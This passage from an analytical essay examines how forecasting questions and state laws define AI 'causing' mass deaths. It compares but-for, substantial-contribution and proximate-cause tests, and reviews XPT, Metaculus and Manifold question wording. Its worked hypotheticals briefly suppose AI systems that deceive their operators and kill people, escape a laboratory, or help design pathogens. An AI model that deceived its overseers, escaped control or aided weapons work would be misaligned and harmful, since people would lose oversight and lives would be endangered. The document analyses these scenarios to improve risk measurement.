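The ranking also depends on how the resolver divides up the causes. Suppose investigators estimate that the model did 40% of the work on the pathogen and five people did 12% each. The model ranks first if the resolver compares it with each person separately, but the group ranks first, with 60%, if the resolver counts the five people as one cause. The wording of a question about "AI" encourages resolvers to compare AI with people as a group, and by that comparison few deliberate attacks would ever have AI as their principal cause.

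Readers can add the probabilities together only under the stronger wordings. Suppose a forecaster gives a catastrophe a 10% chance, made up of 4% from AI without nuclear weapons, 3% from nuclear weapons without AI, and 3% from both together, as in the false alarm. With "substantial", the forecaster should say 7% for AI and 6% for nuclear weapons, which add up to 13%. With "principal", the two answers can't add up to more than 10%. If resolvers would name AI in a third of the joint cases and nuclear weapons in the rest, each answer is 5%. So someone who compares a "substantial" forecast for AI with a "principal" forecast for nuclear weapons will overstate AI's share of the danger.

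### Putting a number on contribution

A question writer could try to avoid these words by measuring contribution. Chockler and Halpern (2004), in *Responsibility and Blame*, proposed a measure that they call the degree of responsibility. It is 0 for a factor that wasn't a cause of the event. For a factor that was a cause, it is:

1 / (k + 1)

Here k is the smallest number of other things that would have to change before the factor became decisive. A but-for cause is already decisive, so k is 0 and the degree is 1.

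Their main example is an election with 11 voters. If the winner gets six votes and the loser five, any of the six could have reversed the result by switching, so each has a degree of responsibility of 1. If the winner gets all 11, five others would have to switch, making the vote 6–5, before any one voter could reverse the result, so each voter's degree is 1/6. In a 1,001–0 vote, it would be 1/501.

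The voters could instead be 11 AI systems that watch for missiles, with a counterattack going ahead if at least six report an attack. If all 11 wrongly report one, each has a degree of 1/6. If only six do, each of the six has a degree of 1. For a question about AI as a whole, though, the 11 systems are a single factor, and its degree is 1 in both cases because there would have been no counterattack without their reports.

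*Cause, Responsibility, and Blame* (2014) extends the example to voters with unequal power. One voter controls eight votes, another controls three, and both support the winner. The first voter's degree of responsibility is 1. The second's is 1/2, because those three votes would be decisive if the first voter split the eight evenly. If a general with eight votes and an AI system with three both voted for a counterattack, the system's degree of responsibility would also be 1/2.

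The measure handles the polluted creek from the previous section better than the but-for test does, but its result depends on how changes are counted. AI ran six of the 26 mills, people ran the other 20, and any 15 were enough to ruin the land. AI's six become decisive once six human mills close, leaving 14. If each mill has its own owner, that is six changes, and AI's degree is 1/7. If one company owns all 20 and can close six with one decision, that is one change, and AI's degree is 1/2, even though the pollution is the same.

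Pre-emption raises a similar problem. Chockler and Halpern imagine that Suzy and Billy both throw rocks at a bottle and Suzy's hits first. Billy never misses, so his rock would have broken the bottle if hers hadn't. If we may hold fixed that Billy's rock didn't hit anything, Suzy's throw has a degree of responsibility of 1. If we rule that out as unrealistic, we have to suppose that Billy doesn't throw, and that one change lowers her degree to 1/2. A model that designed a pathogen while a virologist stood ready to do the same work is in Suzy's position, so its degree could also be either 1 or 1/2.

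A resolver who isn't sure of the facts can average the degree of responsibility over the possibilities, weighted by their probabilities. If there's a 70% chance that the group had no fallback, which gives a degree of 1, and a 30% chance that it had one, which gives 1/2, the expected degree is 0.85. Chockler and Halpern calculate what they call the degree of blame this way, using what the person knew before acting.

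Question writers don't seem to have adopted this measure, probably in part because they would have to publish a causal model of a disaster that hasn't happened yet, or trust the resolver to build one afterwards. The mills example shows how much the result depends on the details of the model. Question writers would also have to choose a threshold, and 1/2 is no less arbitrary than "substantial". Chockler and Halpern prove that the calculation can be very hard for large models, though a model of one attack would probably be small.

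I think the more basic reason is that the number measures how close a factor came to being decisive, which isn't what most people mean by a large contribution. A laboratory's only electricity supply gets a degree of 1, and so does a model that fixed a single bug nobody else could have fixed. A model that did nearly all of the design with a virologist standing by might get 1/2. The degrees also don't add up to 1. In the 6–5 election, the six majority voters each have a degree of 1, so the measure can't pick out a principal cause.

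### The wording in California and New York

Legislators in two American states chose "materially contribute" as the causal standard for mass harm from AI. Their laws regulate "frontier developers", the companies that use the most computing power to train their models.

California's SB 53, whose duties began on January 1, 2026 (CalMatters, 2025), defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a developer's work on a frontier model will "materially contribute" to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage (AGORA, *California SB 53 September 2025*, 2025). The harm must come from a single incident in which the model does one of several things, such as giving expert-level help with a biological weapon or evading its developer's control. An earlier draft used the same causal wording but set the threshold at more than 100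 people, according to an analysis for the California State Assembly.

The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI safety and education act* (2025), known as the RAISE Act, originally defined a critical harm as one that a developer's model "caused or materially enabled". If a human inflicted the harm, the developer's activities also had to be a "substantial factor" in it, and the human's conduct had to be foreseeable and preventable. In March 2026 the state replaced this text with one much closer to California's, as Cooley's *New York's Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026) describes. The new definition drops the special rule for human actors, although developers can still argue that another person or factor was responsible. The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* (2026) gives the new definition's effective date.

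| Law | Causal words | People killed or seriously injured | Status in October 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| SB 53 (California) | "materially contribute" | More than 50 | In force |
| RAISE Act, 2025 text | "caused or materially enabled" | 100 or more | Repealed and replaced |
| RAISE Act, 2026 text | "materially contribute" | More than 50 | Takes effect January 1, 2027 |

Neither state defines "materially", but both exclude risks from information that is publicly available in a similar form from a source other than a foundation model (a general-purpose AI model). This exclusion works like a but-for test for information. A model that merely repeats a textbook falls outside the definition, but one that does new design work probably falls inside it, even if the group could have done the same work with the textbook and more time.

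The definition covers possible future harm, because developers have to assess the risk before anyone dies. Both states also require developers to report "critical safety incidents" after they happen, and the definitions of those incidents use different causal words. One kind of incident is a loss of control of a model "causing death or bodily injury", so a single death is enough. Another is a theft of a model's weights (the numbers that determine how it behaves) that "results in" death or injury. A court that followed *Burrage* would probably read "results in" as a but-for test, so one law may contain two causal standards.

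A forecasting question could copy "materially contribute", but its writer would still have to say how large a contribution must be to count as material. The states' own findings may not help much, because California's annual reports on critical safety incidents begin in 2027 and New York's in 2028, and both will contain only anonymised, aggregated information.

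## Proximate cause and intervening human acts

Even if an AI system is a but-for cause of a million deaths and contributed a great deal to them, a court could still refuse to attribute the deaths to the people who built it because somebody else chose to kill. That decision concerns proximate cause. After establishing factual cause, a court decides whether the connection was close enough, or of the right kind, for the defendant to be liable.

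The proximate cause requirement keeps liability from reaching very remote causes. In an example from Honoré's entry in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, a doctor who fails to prescribe an effective contraceptive isn't responsible for a murder that the resulting child grows up to commit.

Lawyers have no single agreed test for proximate cause. The current entry in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy lists the usual ones, including that the cause must be direct, the harm must be foreseeable, and the route between them must not be freakish. Court decisions show that these tests aren't equivalent, though people often treat them as synonyms. So a question writer who puts "proximate cause" in a causal clause still has to say which version they mean. The two main versions are foreseeability and the scope of the risk.

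### Foreseeability and the scope of the risk

The standard example is a New York case about an accident on a railway platform. A man carrying a package ran for a moving train, and two guards knocked the package onto the rails while helping him aboard. It contained fireworks, which exploded, and the shock threw down some scales at the other end of the platform. The scales injured Helen Palsgraf, who sued the railway.

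In *Palsgraf v Long Is. R.R. Co*, Cardozo (1928) ruled against Palsgraf for a majority of four judges to three. The package was small and wrapped in newspaper, so nobody could have foreseen that dropping it would endanger a person standing that far away. The ruling was strictly about duty. Cardozo held that the railroad's guards had not been negligent towards Palsgraf, and described the law of causation as "foreign to the case before us".

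Judge Andrews's dissent does deal with proximate cause. He thought the guards had wronged everyone they injured, and that the court only had to decide how far to follow the consequences. He wrote that courts stop at some point for reasons of convenience, public policy and "a rough sense of justice". The factors he suggested considering include the distance in time and space, the number of intervening causes, and whether a prudent person would have foreseen the result. But he applied foresight from a later starting point than Cardozo did. Before the package fell, nobody would have expected it to hurt Palsgraf, but Andrews took the explosion as given, which made an injury to someone 25 or 30 feet away likely.

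If a forecasting question counts only deaths that were foreseeable, it should specify who must have been able to foresee them and when. On the day a company releases a chatbot, it may be hard to foresee that anyone will use it to start an epidemic, but mass deaths are easy to foresee once a user has asked it how to make a pathogen spread faster.

The American Law Institute's third Restatement replaces the term "proximate cause" with "scope of liability" (Steenson, 2023). Under § 29, an actor is liable only for harms that result from "the risks that made the actor's conduct tortious" (quoted in H2O). To apply this test, you list the dangers that made the conduct wrongful, then check whether the harm came from one of them. For example, pushing a man onto a moving train is careless because he might fall, or because his package might break or land on someone's foot. If the package explodes instead,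 the person who pushed him isn't liable under this test for the harm from the explosion.

Honoré gives a clearer example. Suppose a rule requires factories to fence their machines. A factory ignores the rule, and the noise of an unfenced machine harms a worker psychologically. A fence would have muffled the noise enough to prevent the harm, so the missing fence was a but-for cause. But the rule was meant to keep workers from touching the machines, so the worker can't base a claim on the missing fence.

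Whether a harm falls within a risk can depend on how broadly someone describes the risk. In another of Honoré's cases, a person wrongfully blocks a path and forces a pedestrian to walk beside a canal, where a passer-by throws the pedestrian in. The harm is within the risk if the risk is described as ending up in the canal, but perhaps not if it is described as slipping. Similarly, a risk described as "misuse by terrorists" covers more deaths than one described as "amateurs copying a known virus".

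Either test would exclude many coincidences. *Paroline v. U.S.* (2014), excerpted in H2O's *Scope of the Risk*, says that proximate cause rules out consequences better described as "mere fortuity". That would also exclude the case of the train that an AI scheduler delayed into the path of a flood.

### When a later act breaks the chain

Lawyers call a later act superseding if it relieves the earlier actor of liability, and merely intervening if it doesn't. Knobe and Shapiro, in *Proximate Cause Explained*, start with a case that has several intervening acts. Shortly before Christmas 1924, William Markowitz illegally sold an air rifle to a 13-year-old. The boy's mother tried to return it, but Markowitz refused, so she hid it. Six months later her son found it, and he and a friend took turns shooting at a target. A shot blinded a seven-year-old in one eye. The court held Markowitz liable despite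 what the mother and the boys had done in between.

The usual explanation is that foreseeable acts and events don't break the chain of causation. If somebody carelessly starts a fire and an ordinary wind spreads it, the wind doesn't break the chain. Later negligence usually doesn't either, so a driver who injures a pedestrian generally remains liable when a doctor makes an ordinary mistake treating the injury. An existing condition doesn't break the chain, however unusual it was, but an extraordinarily large natural event that comes afterwards does. So if an AI error shut down a power grid that engineers had neglected for years, the neglect would not break the chain, but an unprecedented earthquake the next day might.

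Courts treat deliberate wrongdoing differently from negligence. A city that left a dangerous excavation open was liable when someone negligently forced a person into it, but not in similar cases where someone pushed the victim in on purpose.

Hart and Honoré explained decisions like these by saying that a free, deliberate act intended to bring about the harm normally breaks the causal chain. Lipton (1992), in *Causation Outside the Law*, describes their broader claim that courts rely on distinctions people already make in ordinary causal judgments. Honoré also defends the rule by arguing that it lets our achievements and failures be our own. Without it, a student's success in an exam would belong equally to the parents, teachers and doctors who made it possible.

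Not every deliberate act qualifies. According to the current Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry, the later actor must:

- intend the harm, or sometimes be reckless about it
- act voluntarily, without being under threat, natural necessity or a legal duty
- be a responsible agent, rather than a small child or someone who is insane or very drunk
- have a motive that the earlier actor didn't supply

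The requirement of an independent motive could matter a great deal for AI, because a system might persuade someone to attack or give a general a false reason to order an attack. A resolver who checks only whether a human made the final decision would miss these cases.

The rule also has an exception when the later act was the risk that made the earlier conduct wrongful. In *Hines v. Garrett* (1921), a railway carried an 18-year-old woman past her station and left her to walk back along the tracks at night, and two men raped her. The Virginia Supreme Court ruled against the railway even though the crimes were deliberate, because the railway's negligence consisted of exposing her to such an attack. A hotel that leaves its safe unlocked is liable for the same reason when a burglar takes a guest's jewellery. The Colorado Supreme Court (2024) recounts a lower court's statement that even an intentional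 crime doesn't break the causal chain if the crime was foreseeable and the harm was within the reasonably foreseeable risks.

For AI, the exception could easily cover more cases than the rule, because safeguards against misuse are meant to stop users who intend harm. The answer in the pathogen case therefore depends on whether anyone had a duty to guard against such a group. Honoré reports a general criticism, which also applies here, that the doctrine's criteria are too vague to settle controversial cases, so a court applying them is really deciding whether to impose liability.

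### Two meanings of "proximate"

So far "proximate" has meant something like "attributable". In biology and ordinary speech it means nearest in the chain, as opposed to ultimate. A biologist might say shorter days are the proximate cause of a bird's migration, and the advantage migration gave its ancestors is the ultimate cause. H2O warns law students about confusing the two meanings, since the defendant's link is often not the closest to the injury in space or time. Markowitz, for example, sold the rifle six months before the pellet injured the child's eye.

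If "proximate" means physically nearest, AI is almost never the proximate cause of a death, because the pathogen or the missile is nearer. Even when an AI system controls a drone from take-off to impact, the explosives are the nearest cause. On a less literal reading, "proximate" might refer to the nearest decision. AI would then qualify if it launched the missile itself, but not if it advised the general who did.

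A question that says only that AI must be "a proximate cause", a phrase FRI has used, can be read either way. Suppose a forecaster sees a 5% chance of a disaster that lawyers would attribute to AI, and a 0.1% chance of one in which AI is the last link before the deaths. If she is 70% sure that the resolver will use the legal meaning, she should forecast about 3.5%. Most readers couldn't tell that this number included a guess about which meaning the resolver would use.

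As with "primary cause", the choice between "a" and "the" matters. Knobe and Shapiro note that two events can both be proximate causes of the same result, which fits "a proximate cause" but not a literal reading of "the proximate cause".

| Wording | If "proximate" means attributable | If "proximate" means nearest |
|---|---|---|
| "a proximate cause" | AI passes even if the deaths are also attributable to people | AI passes if it was one of the last links |
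| "the proximate cause" | Read literally, AI passes only if the deaths are attributable to nothing else | AI passes only if it was the last link |

Lawyers who write "the proximate cause" don't always mean that there was only one. Andrews used the phrase in the same opinion in which he said that no event has a sole cause. A resolver with legal training might therefore ignore the word "the", while a forecaster without that training might take it to rule out every disaster in which people share the blame.

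### Who is the actor?

The legal meaning of proximate cause may not transfer well to forecasting questions, even when the question writer specifies it. Courts developed proximate cause to decide which persons should pay compensation or go to prison. As Honoré points out, an animal, a vehicle or a fire can cause harm, but in modern law only human beings and bodies such as companies and states can be legally responsible for it. An AI system is not a legal person. Honoré also says that foreseeability can apply only to human conduct. A resolver therefore has to choose a person or organization to assess when deciding whether "AI" was a proximate cause.

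If the developer is the actor, the resolver decides whether the company should have foreseen the deaths and whether a user's deliberate act came between the model's release and the harm. If the user is the actor, a deliberate attack is easy to attribute, because the user's own choice can't break the causal chain it starts. But almost any attack involving AI would then count, however little the AI did, and it would be odd to report the result as a finding about AI rather than about the attacker.

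If the system itself is the actor, the resolver has to decide what it could foresee and what would count as wrongful conduct by it. The system could also be an intervening actor. Suppose a company negligently trains a system that later deceives its operators and kills people. If the system counts as a responsible agent, its deliberate act might break the causal chain from the company's negligence. If it's more like a dangerous dog, its act won't break the chain, because only a responsible agent can break it by choice.

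Another difficulty with the scope-of-risk test is that it starts from tortious conduct. If everyone involved in building and using a system took every reasonable precaution and it still killed a million people, there would be no tortious conduct, and so no risks from that conduct to compare the deaths with. A resolver could then conclude that AI was not a proximate cause of the deaths because nobody had been careless.

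One can reply that question writers are free to define the actor themselves. They could instruct the resolver to treat the developer as the actor, regardless of whether the company would be legally liable. They could also list the risks the question covers, such as loss of control or help with weapons, so that the resolver doesn't have to find that anyone did wrong. Insurance law shows that this can work, since an insurer has to pay for losses caused by the events the policy names, such as fire or flooding, whether or not anyone could have foreseen them.

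I think this reply succeeds, but it leaves little reason to use the legal term. Once a writer has named the actor, listed the risks and said which human acts break the causal chain, the test is complete without the word "proximate", which readers might take to mean "nearest".

Some legal limits on liability would also make no sense in a forecasting question. New York courts used to hold a person who negligently started a fire liable for only the first building it burned, because paying for a whole town would have been too great a burden. Resolving a forecasting question doesn't require anyone to pay damages, so a resolver has no comparable reason to count only the deaths at the first hospital affected.

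### Norms and the choice of cause

Knobe and Shapiro argue that rulings on proximate cause mostly follow the ordinary concept of a cause, which depends on whether the events were normal. If they are right, the meaning of a causal clause would gradually change as ideas of what is normal change.

In one experiment, a professor and an administrative assistant each take a pen from a receptionist's desk, leaving her none when she needs to write down a message. Only administrative assistants are allowed to take the pens. Both acts were necessary for the problem, but participants tended to say that the professor caused it and the assistant didn't. People can also single out a cause because it is rare. For example, they would credit a good mood to the sunshine and not to the oxygen in the air, although both were necessary.

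Knobe and Shapiro use abnormality to explain why some later acts supersede earlier ones. When a result needs two factors, the more abnormal one makes the other seem less of a cause. Deliberately pushing someone into an excavation is worse than carelessly leaving it open, so the push supersedes. Markowitz, who sold a rifle to a child, stayed liable because the mother's failure to hide it well was no worse than the sale.

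They illustrate the pattern with a formula from Thomas Icard and colleagues. Let c be the probability that someone thinking about the case imagines the factor happening, which is higher for normal factors. Then:

causal strength = (1 − c) × necessity + c × sufficiency

A factor is necessary to the extent that the result would not have happened without it, and sufficient to the extent that the result would have happened with it even if other things had been somewhat different.

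Applied to AI, the formula gives a striking prediction. Suppose an attack requires both AI's help and a human decision to kill. AI's necessity is 1, because the attack fails without it. Its sufficiency is the probability that people imagine the human decision also happening, which I'll set at 0.2 because such decisions are abnormal. The table shows what happens as c for the use of AI rises from 0.1 to 0.9:

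| Factor | Causal strength when AI use is rare | Causal strength when AI use is normal |
|---|---|---|
| AI's help | 0.92 | 0.28 |
| The human decision | 0.82 | 0.98 |

AI does the same thing in both columns. But once its use is normal, people would be much less inclined to call it the cause, and would rank the human decision above it. A question that opens in the 2020s and resolves decades later could therefore get a different answer from the one its first forecasters expected for the same facts.

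The prediction reverses when either factor alone would have been enough. AI's necessity is then 0 and its sufficiency is 1, so its causal strength equals c and rises from 0.1 to 0.9 as its use becomes normal. Experiments support this reversal. In one, a motion detector goes off if anyone enters a room, and Suzy and Billy arrive together. Participants rated Billy as less of a cause when his boss had told him to stay away than when he was allowed to come.

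Knobe and Shapiro report growing agreement that the experimental patterns are real but much less agreement about what explains them, and they expect the formula to need serious revision. One rival explanation is that people call someone a cause because they want to blame that person. Another experiment counts against this explanation. Sue legally buys the left half of a pair of bookends, and her husband Bill gets the right half. People see Sue as less of a cause of the couple's owning the pair if Bill stole his half than if he bought it, even though owning bookends is harmless and nobody needs to excuse Sue.

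The legal evidence is weaker. Knobe and Shapiro compared their account with cases in a leading textbook. It fits many of them but gives the wrong answer for the railway in *Hines* and the hotel safe. They handle these two cases by adding an exception for people who had a duty to protect the victim, but acknowledge that no study yet supports it. The account is therefore least reliable in the cases most like a developer failing to guard against misuse, which are also the most important ones for questions about AI.

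Which norm the AI's part in a disaster violates also matters. People judge what is normal by both what is common and what is right. If every hospital uses an AI system to set doses, relying on it will seem as ordinary as relying on electricity, but a tenfold overdose will still seem abnormal. I therefore expect the drift to have more effect when people cause the disaster and the AI works as intended than when the AI malfunctions. A question writer could try to limit the drift by telling the resolver to disregard how common or accepted the use of AI was at the time.

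## What the XPT and Metaculus questions say

Published questions about deaths from AI seldom use one causal test in its pure form. The XPT definition combines parts of all three tests in two sentences, and Metaculus users are still forecasting under part of that definition. Other question writers used a single causal word or relied on rules about human orders and mistakes.

### The XPT definition

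FRI asked XPT participants for the probability that AI "will cause human extinction or reduce the global population below 5,000" by 2030, 2050 and 2100. FRI's overview, *Summary of posts on XPT forecasts on AI risk and timelines*, gives figures for "catastrophic and extinction risk from AI", but readers have to follow a link to the resolution criteria to find out what "from" covers.

McCaslin and colleagues, several of whom also worked on the tournament, restate the definition. Extinction was "due to AI" if AI was "the direct or proximate cause of the deaths". This includes events that would not have occurred, or would have been "extremely unlikely to occur", "but for" AI's "substantial involvement" in the year before the event. Because this is a restatement, small words such as "the" may differ from the text that participants saw.

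The restatement covers only extinction. The catastrophe question, about the deaths of more than 10% of humans within five years, probably had the same definition of "due to AI", since it would be strange for FRI to use two in one tournament.

"Proximate" points to proximate cause, "but for" to the but-for test, and "substantial involvement" to substantial contribution. Deleting one phrase at a time shows what each does:

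| Deleted words | Effect | A disaster whose answer could change |
|---|---|---|
| "direct or proximate cause" | May count more disasters | A group needs a model to design its pathogen, then releases it on purpose |
| The "but for" condition | Counts more disasters | A model designs the pathogen, but the group could have built it from textbooks |
| "extremely unlikely to occur" | May count fewer disasters | Without AI, the group had one chance in 500 of success |
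| "substantial" | Counts more disasters | A translation program gets one word of an ultimatum wrong, and a nuclear war follows |
| "within one year prior to the event" | Counts more disasters | Two countries fight a nuclear war over a border that an AI system drew ten years earlier |

FRI presumably added "extremely unlikely" to loosen the but-for test, because nobody can show that a disaster was impossible without AI. But the phrase could also make the test stricter. It would be redundant if "would not have occurred" already covered disasters that would *probably* not have happened without AI. A resolver who assumes that every phrase has a purpose might therefore require near certainty, and answer no if the disaster had a 30% chance of happening without AI.

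In the phrase "direct or proximate", "proximate" more likely has its legal meaning, because if it meant nearest in the causal chain, it would nearly repeat "direct". On that reading, "direct" covers cases where an AI system itself kills people, and "proximate" covers deaths further down the chain that people would still attribute to AI.

It is harder to tell how the two sentences fit together, because "encompasses" can mean "consists of" or just "includes". A strict resolver could require a disaster to satisfy both sentences. Another could read the second sentence as an explanation of the first, so that any disaster that needed AI's substantial involvement would count and the law of proximate cause would not apply. A third could read the second sentence as a set of examples, so that disasters that AI directly caused could also count even if they would have happened anyway.

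Suppose a group needs an AI model's help to design a pathogen, then releases the pathogen on purpose. A resolver who thinks a deliberate attack breaks the causal chain would answer no if both sentences are requirements, and yes if the second explains the first. Or suppose an AI system and a human commander independently launch enough missiles to kill nearly everyone. The disaster would have happened without AI, so a resolver could answer yes only by treating the second sentence as a set of examples.

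Reading the second sentence as an explanation is probably best. Few forecasters know any tort law, and on this reading they don't need to.

The definition also helps settle what to remove from the imagined world. A resolver removes only AI's substantial involvement in this disaster during the year before it. Hospitals and power grids keep their software, so the resolver doesn't have to imagine all AI failing at once. Anything AI did more than a year before the disaster also stays. Suppose an AI model finishes designing a pathogen for a group 13 months before the group releases it, and in the last year AI only books the group's flights. In the imagined world, the group still has the design and books its own flights, so the disaster doesn't count as AI-caused.

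It's unclear where that year ends. "The event" could be the start of the disaster or the moment when the population drops below 5,000. An epidemic might take three years to reduce humanity to that number. If the resolver counts back from that moment, a model's design of the pathogen would fall outside the limit, as would AI's part in most slow extinctions. Counting back from the first infection seems more sensible and is consistent with the word "event".

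The restatement does not mention human intentions, orders or mistakes. "Involvement" can describe AI used as a tool or AI acting on its own, and participants considered both. Some of the teams' written arguments concerned an AI system that releases a pathogen, accidentally or deliberately, while others concerned armed forces that adopt AI for strategic planning and end up in a nuclear war. That war could count if the AI's advice was recent, substantial and necessary, even if people gave every order.

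After the tournament, FRI ran a survey that dropped the causal clause. FRI asked participants to assume that artificial general intelligence (roughly, AI that can fully substitute for human labour) had arrived by 2070, and then to give the probability of human extinction by 2100 or 2200. The question gave no further details about extinction, so taken literally it would include extinction caused by an asteroid. FRI reported the answers as "AI extinction risk", and most participants probably understood the question that way given everything else they had been discussing.

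### FRI's later versions

McCaslin and colleagues defined extinction from AI "as in the 2022 XPT", but they also give a shorter version. In that version, their study's "ultimate question" is whether the human population will fall below 5,000 before 2100 with AI as "a proximate cause of such reduction".

This is a different question if read alone. It replaces "the" with "a" and omits the but-for condition and the one-year limit. "Such reduction" covers missing births as well as deaths, though missing births alone could hardly determine the answer. If nobody had a child after 2030, the youngest people would be about 70 in 2100, and far more than 5,000 of them would probably still be alive.

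Some interviewees may not have applied either version. McCaslin and colleagues advise anyone running similar interviews to keep a short definition of the outcome ready in case somebody asks for it. They add that interviewers can tell people to consider the outcome "in a common sense way", since forecasting it isn't the aim of the exercise. That is reasonable for collecting question ideas. But if the study's own interviewers did the same, the probabilities people gave at the start of their interviews may reflect different ideas of what "AI causes extinction" means.

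In August 2024 McCaslin and colleagues invited Metaculus users to forecast the ultimate question and four others from the study. lbiii (2024) posted the ultimate question as *Before 2100, will AI cause the human population to fall below 5000*, a headline whose only causal language is the word "cause". The fine print repeats the second sentence of the XPT definition, which includes the "but for" condition, "substantial involvement" and the one-year limit.

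That fine print counts disasters that would have been extremely unlikely without AI, not only those that would have been impossible. It also sets a time limit, which is easy to overlook and could matter a great deal on a question that stays open until 2100.

### The question about a million deaths

McCaslin and colleagues used different wording from the XPT formula in "AI-related deaths", their question about a disaster that kills more than a million people. The question requires that "AI system(s) cause the deaths", either in a single incident or in related incidents within a single year, but it doesn't define "cause". The one-year limit applies to the time between incidents and not to the time between the AI's involvement and the deaths, so a model's work in 2030 could count towards deaths in 2045.

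A separate condition, described in the first section, covers human acts. It requires a panel to find that the humans in nominal control didn't intend the deaths. The condition applies only "if such humans exist", so a system that nobody controls meets it automatically.

The question also requires a panel to find, within two years, that the world's response has reduced the probability of a similar incident in the next three years by less than 10%. So AI could kill two million people without anyone intending it, and the question would still resolve no if governments responded well. This condition also involves a causal claim, because the panel has to compare the risk after the response with what the risk would have been without it. That is the same kind of comparison as the but-for test, applied to governments instead of AI.

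The headline of Metaculus' *If, before 2050, AI kills more than 1 million people* (2024) asks whether the policy response will be insufficient. This makes the deaths a condition for asking about the response, whereas FRI's original made them part of the answer. If a resolver decides that people, not AI, "caused" a disaster, and nothing else qualifies, FRI's question resolves no. The condition in the Metaculus headline would not be met, so there would be no response to judge and the question would naturally be annulled.

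A Metaculus forecaster therefore doesn't have to estimate how likely AI is to kill a million people, but still has to decide which disasters the word "kills" covers. If it covers terrorist attacks that a model helped with, the forecaster has to predict how governments would respond to terrorism. If it covers only disasters caused by systems that escape human control, the forecaster has to predict how governments would respond to something they have never faced on that scale.

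The prediction market Manifold has another version, *Conditional on the following events, before 2100, will AI cause the human*, in which users bet on extinction given each of eight possible developments. These include an "AI catastrophe" with an insufficient response and one with a sufficient response. According to the Manifold description, the questions are "only slightly edited" from the study, but "cause the deaths", "kills" and "AI catastrophe" could lead a careful resolver to different answers, particularly when people and AI share responsibility.

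### Other causal wording in FRI's study

FRI's question writers tried to keep the meaning of each expert's suggestion while making the question resolvable and easy to forecast. They considered examples of wrong yes and no answers, and sometimes removed conditions to save forecasters effort. McCaslin and colleagues print the experts' suggestions next to the finished questions, so readers can see what the writers added to or removed from the causal wording.

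One expert suggested a question about at least 10,000 deaths from "an unforeseen accident or malicious actor (including the AI itself)", which would cover the pathogen case. The finished question requires only that AI "is the cause of death" of 10,000 people within one year, before 2070. This wording leaves out any mention of malicious actors, and "the cause" could suggest that deaths they bring about using AI don't count.

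Another question requires AI to be "the cause" of at least 100 deaths, or of more than $1 billion in damage, within one year. A further condition is that later analyses "can not attribute the incident entirely to human error/malice". In the false-alarm case, where a general has time to check an AI system's warning but doesn't, investigators would blame both the general and the system. They wouldn't attribute the deaths entirely to human error, so this condition wouldn't exclude them. The pathogen case is less clear. Investigators who think the group alone was responsible would attribute the deaths entirely to malice, however much design work the model did.

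A question about biological warfare uses a contribution standard instead. A state must cause at least 100,000 deaths with a contagious weapon by 2070, and credible news reports or a panel must indicate that AI "played a major role in the development" of the weapon. The question requires human intention, and the resolver doesn't have to decide whether the state could have succeeded without AI. "Major" is no easier to measure than "substantial", but it applies to one identifiable task, developing the weapon, and investigators could examine records of that work.

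The "Repeated AI harms" question uses a but-for test and is more specific about what to remove from the imagined world. A panel must conclude that the damage would not have occurred without the AI systems used by a particular large company. The company must have caused at least 1,000 deaths or $10 billion in damage. The wording still doesn't specify whether, in the imagined world, the company could have used a rival's equally good system instead.

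One way FRI's question on nuclear weapons can resolve yes is if a nuclear power suffers a malfunction or a launch and a current or former official states that an AI system caused it. The government must have created the system or contracted for it. The resolver can easily look up such a statement and needs no theory of causation. But officials may prefer to blame software rather than a general, or may keep quiet about a faulty system they paid for, so their statements could be a poor guide to the cause.

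### Ragnarök and "principally"

Metaculus users were forecasting AI catastrophes years before the XPT. The *Ragnarök Question Series* (2018) includes a question on whether a global catastrophe, if one occurs, will be "due to an artificial intelligence failure-mode". The series defines a catastrophe as a fall of at least 10% in the human population within five years. The AI question's fine print requires the catastrophe to result "principally from the deployment of some artificial intelligence system(s)".

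Those words could contain two tests. If they are read in line with *Burrage*, "resulting from" suggests that the catastrophe wouldn't have happened without AI, and "principally" adds that AI must outweigh the other causes. A looser reading would apply only the second test. The two readings would give different results for a war in which an AI system did most of the damage but human pilots could have done the same.

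The headline and the fine print could also be read as covering different disasters. "Failure-mode" suggests that something went wrong with the AI, so someone who read only the headline would leave out a war in which an army used autonomous weapons to destroy a neighbouring country and the weapons worked as intended. Someone who read only the fine print might include that war, because the deaths could come principally from deploying AI systems.

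The word "deployment" creates the reverse problem. If a system escapes from a laboratory during testing and kills people, it has certainly failed, but its developer hadn't deployed it in the usual sense. A literal reading of the fine print might therefore exclude this case, though a resolver could say that running the system at all was a deployment. Excluding it would be strange, because it is close to what many people fear most.

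The deployment can happen any length of time before the catastrophe. The five-year limit applies to the fall in population, as it does to the deaths in the XPT catastrophe question. But births offset deaths in the population count, so more than 10% of people could die within five years without the population falling by 10%.

### Malfunctions, orders and negligence

Metaculus question 7814, *Before 2032, will we see an event precipitated by AI malfunction*, concerns an event that causes at least 100 deaths or at least $1 billion in damage. A related question raises the thresholds to 1,000 deaths or $200 billion. For both, the event must "involve an AI system behaving unexpectedly". An event doesn't count if a human ordered the AI to cause a disaster, or if human negligence caused it, such as a failure to monitor the system properly.

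"Precipitated" doesn't exactly fit any of the three tests. It suggests a trigger, which can be small. For example, a false alarm can precipitate a war without being its principal cause. A great many disasters would count if "precipitated" were the only condition, so most of the limits on what counts come from the rules about malfunctions, orders and negligence.

Excluding disasters that people ordered is fairly simple. The group in the pathogen case told the model what it wanted, so those deaths don't count. The exclusion is harder to apply when someone gives a harmless order and the system does something harmful to carry it out, but the human in that case didn't order a disaster, and the behaviour was presumably unexpected.

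The negligence rule is much harder to apply. When a complicated system fails and kills 100 people, investigators can nearly always find someone who skipped a test or ignored a warning. A strict resolver could exclude almost every malfunction on that basis. A more lenient one might exclude an event only if negligence explained most of it, and the question would then count many ordinary industrial accidents that involved AI. The general's failure to check the satellite images could even determine whether the war counts, because it was one of the causes.

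The scope-of-risk test requires wrongful conduct, but these two questions exclude an event if there is a finding of negligence. The disasters that fit them best are those where everyone took reasonable care and the system still did something unexpected.

People who match questions by subject and threshold can miss a causal difference that reverses the answer. For McCaslin and colleagues' study, a team member compared its questions on AI alignment with existing ones, scoring each from 0 (the same) to 1 (completely different). The question that excludes incidents attributable "entirely" to human error or malice scored 0.2 against Metaculus question 7814, meaning minor differences. Yet in the false-alarm case, the FRI question could count the deaths and the Metaculus question could exclude them. The score isn't really a mistake, because the rater was checking whether FRI's questions covered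 new subjects, and the report gives only the headline of 7814.

### Manifold and the word "directly"

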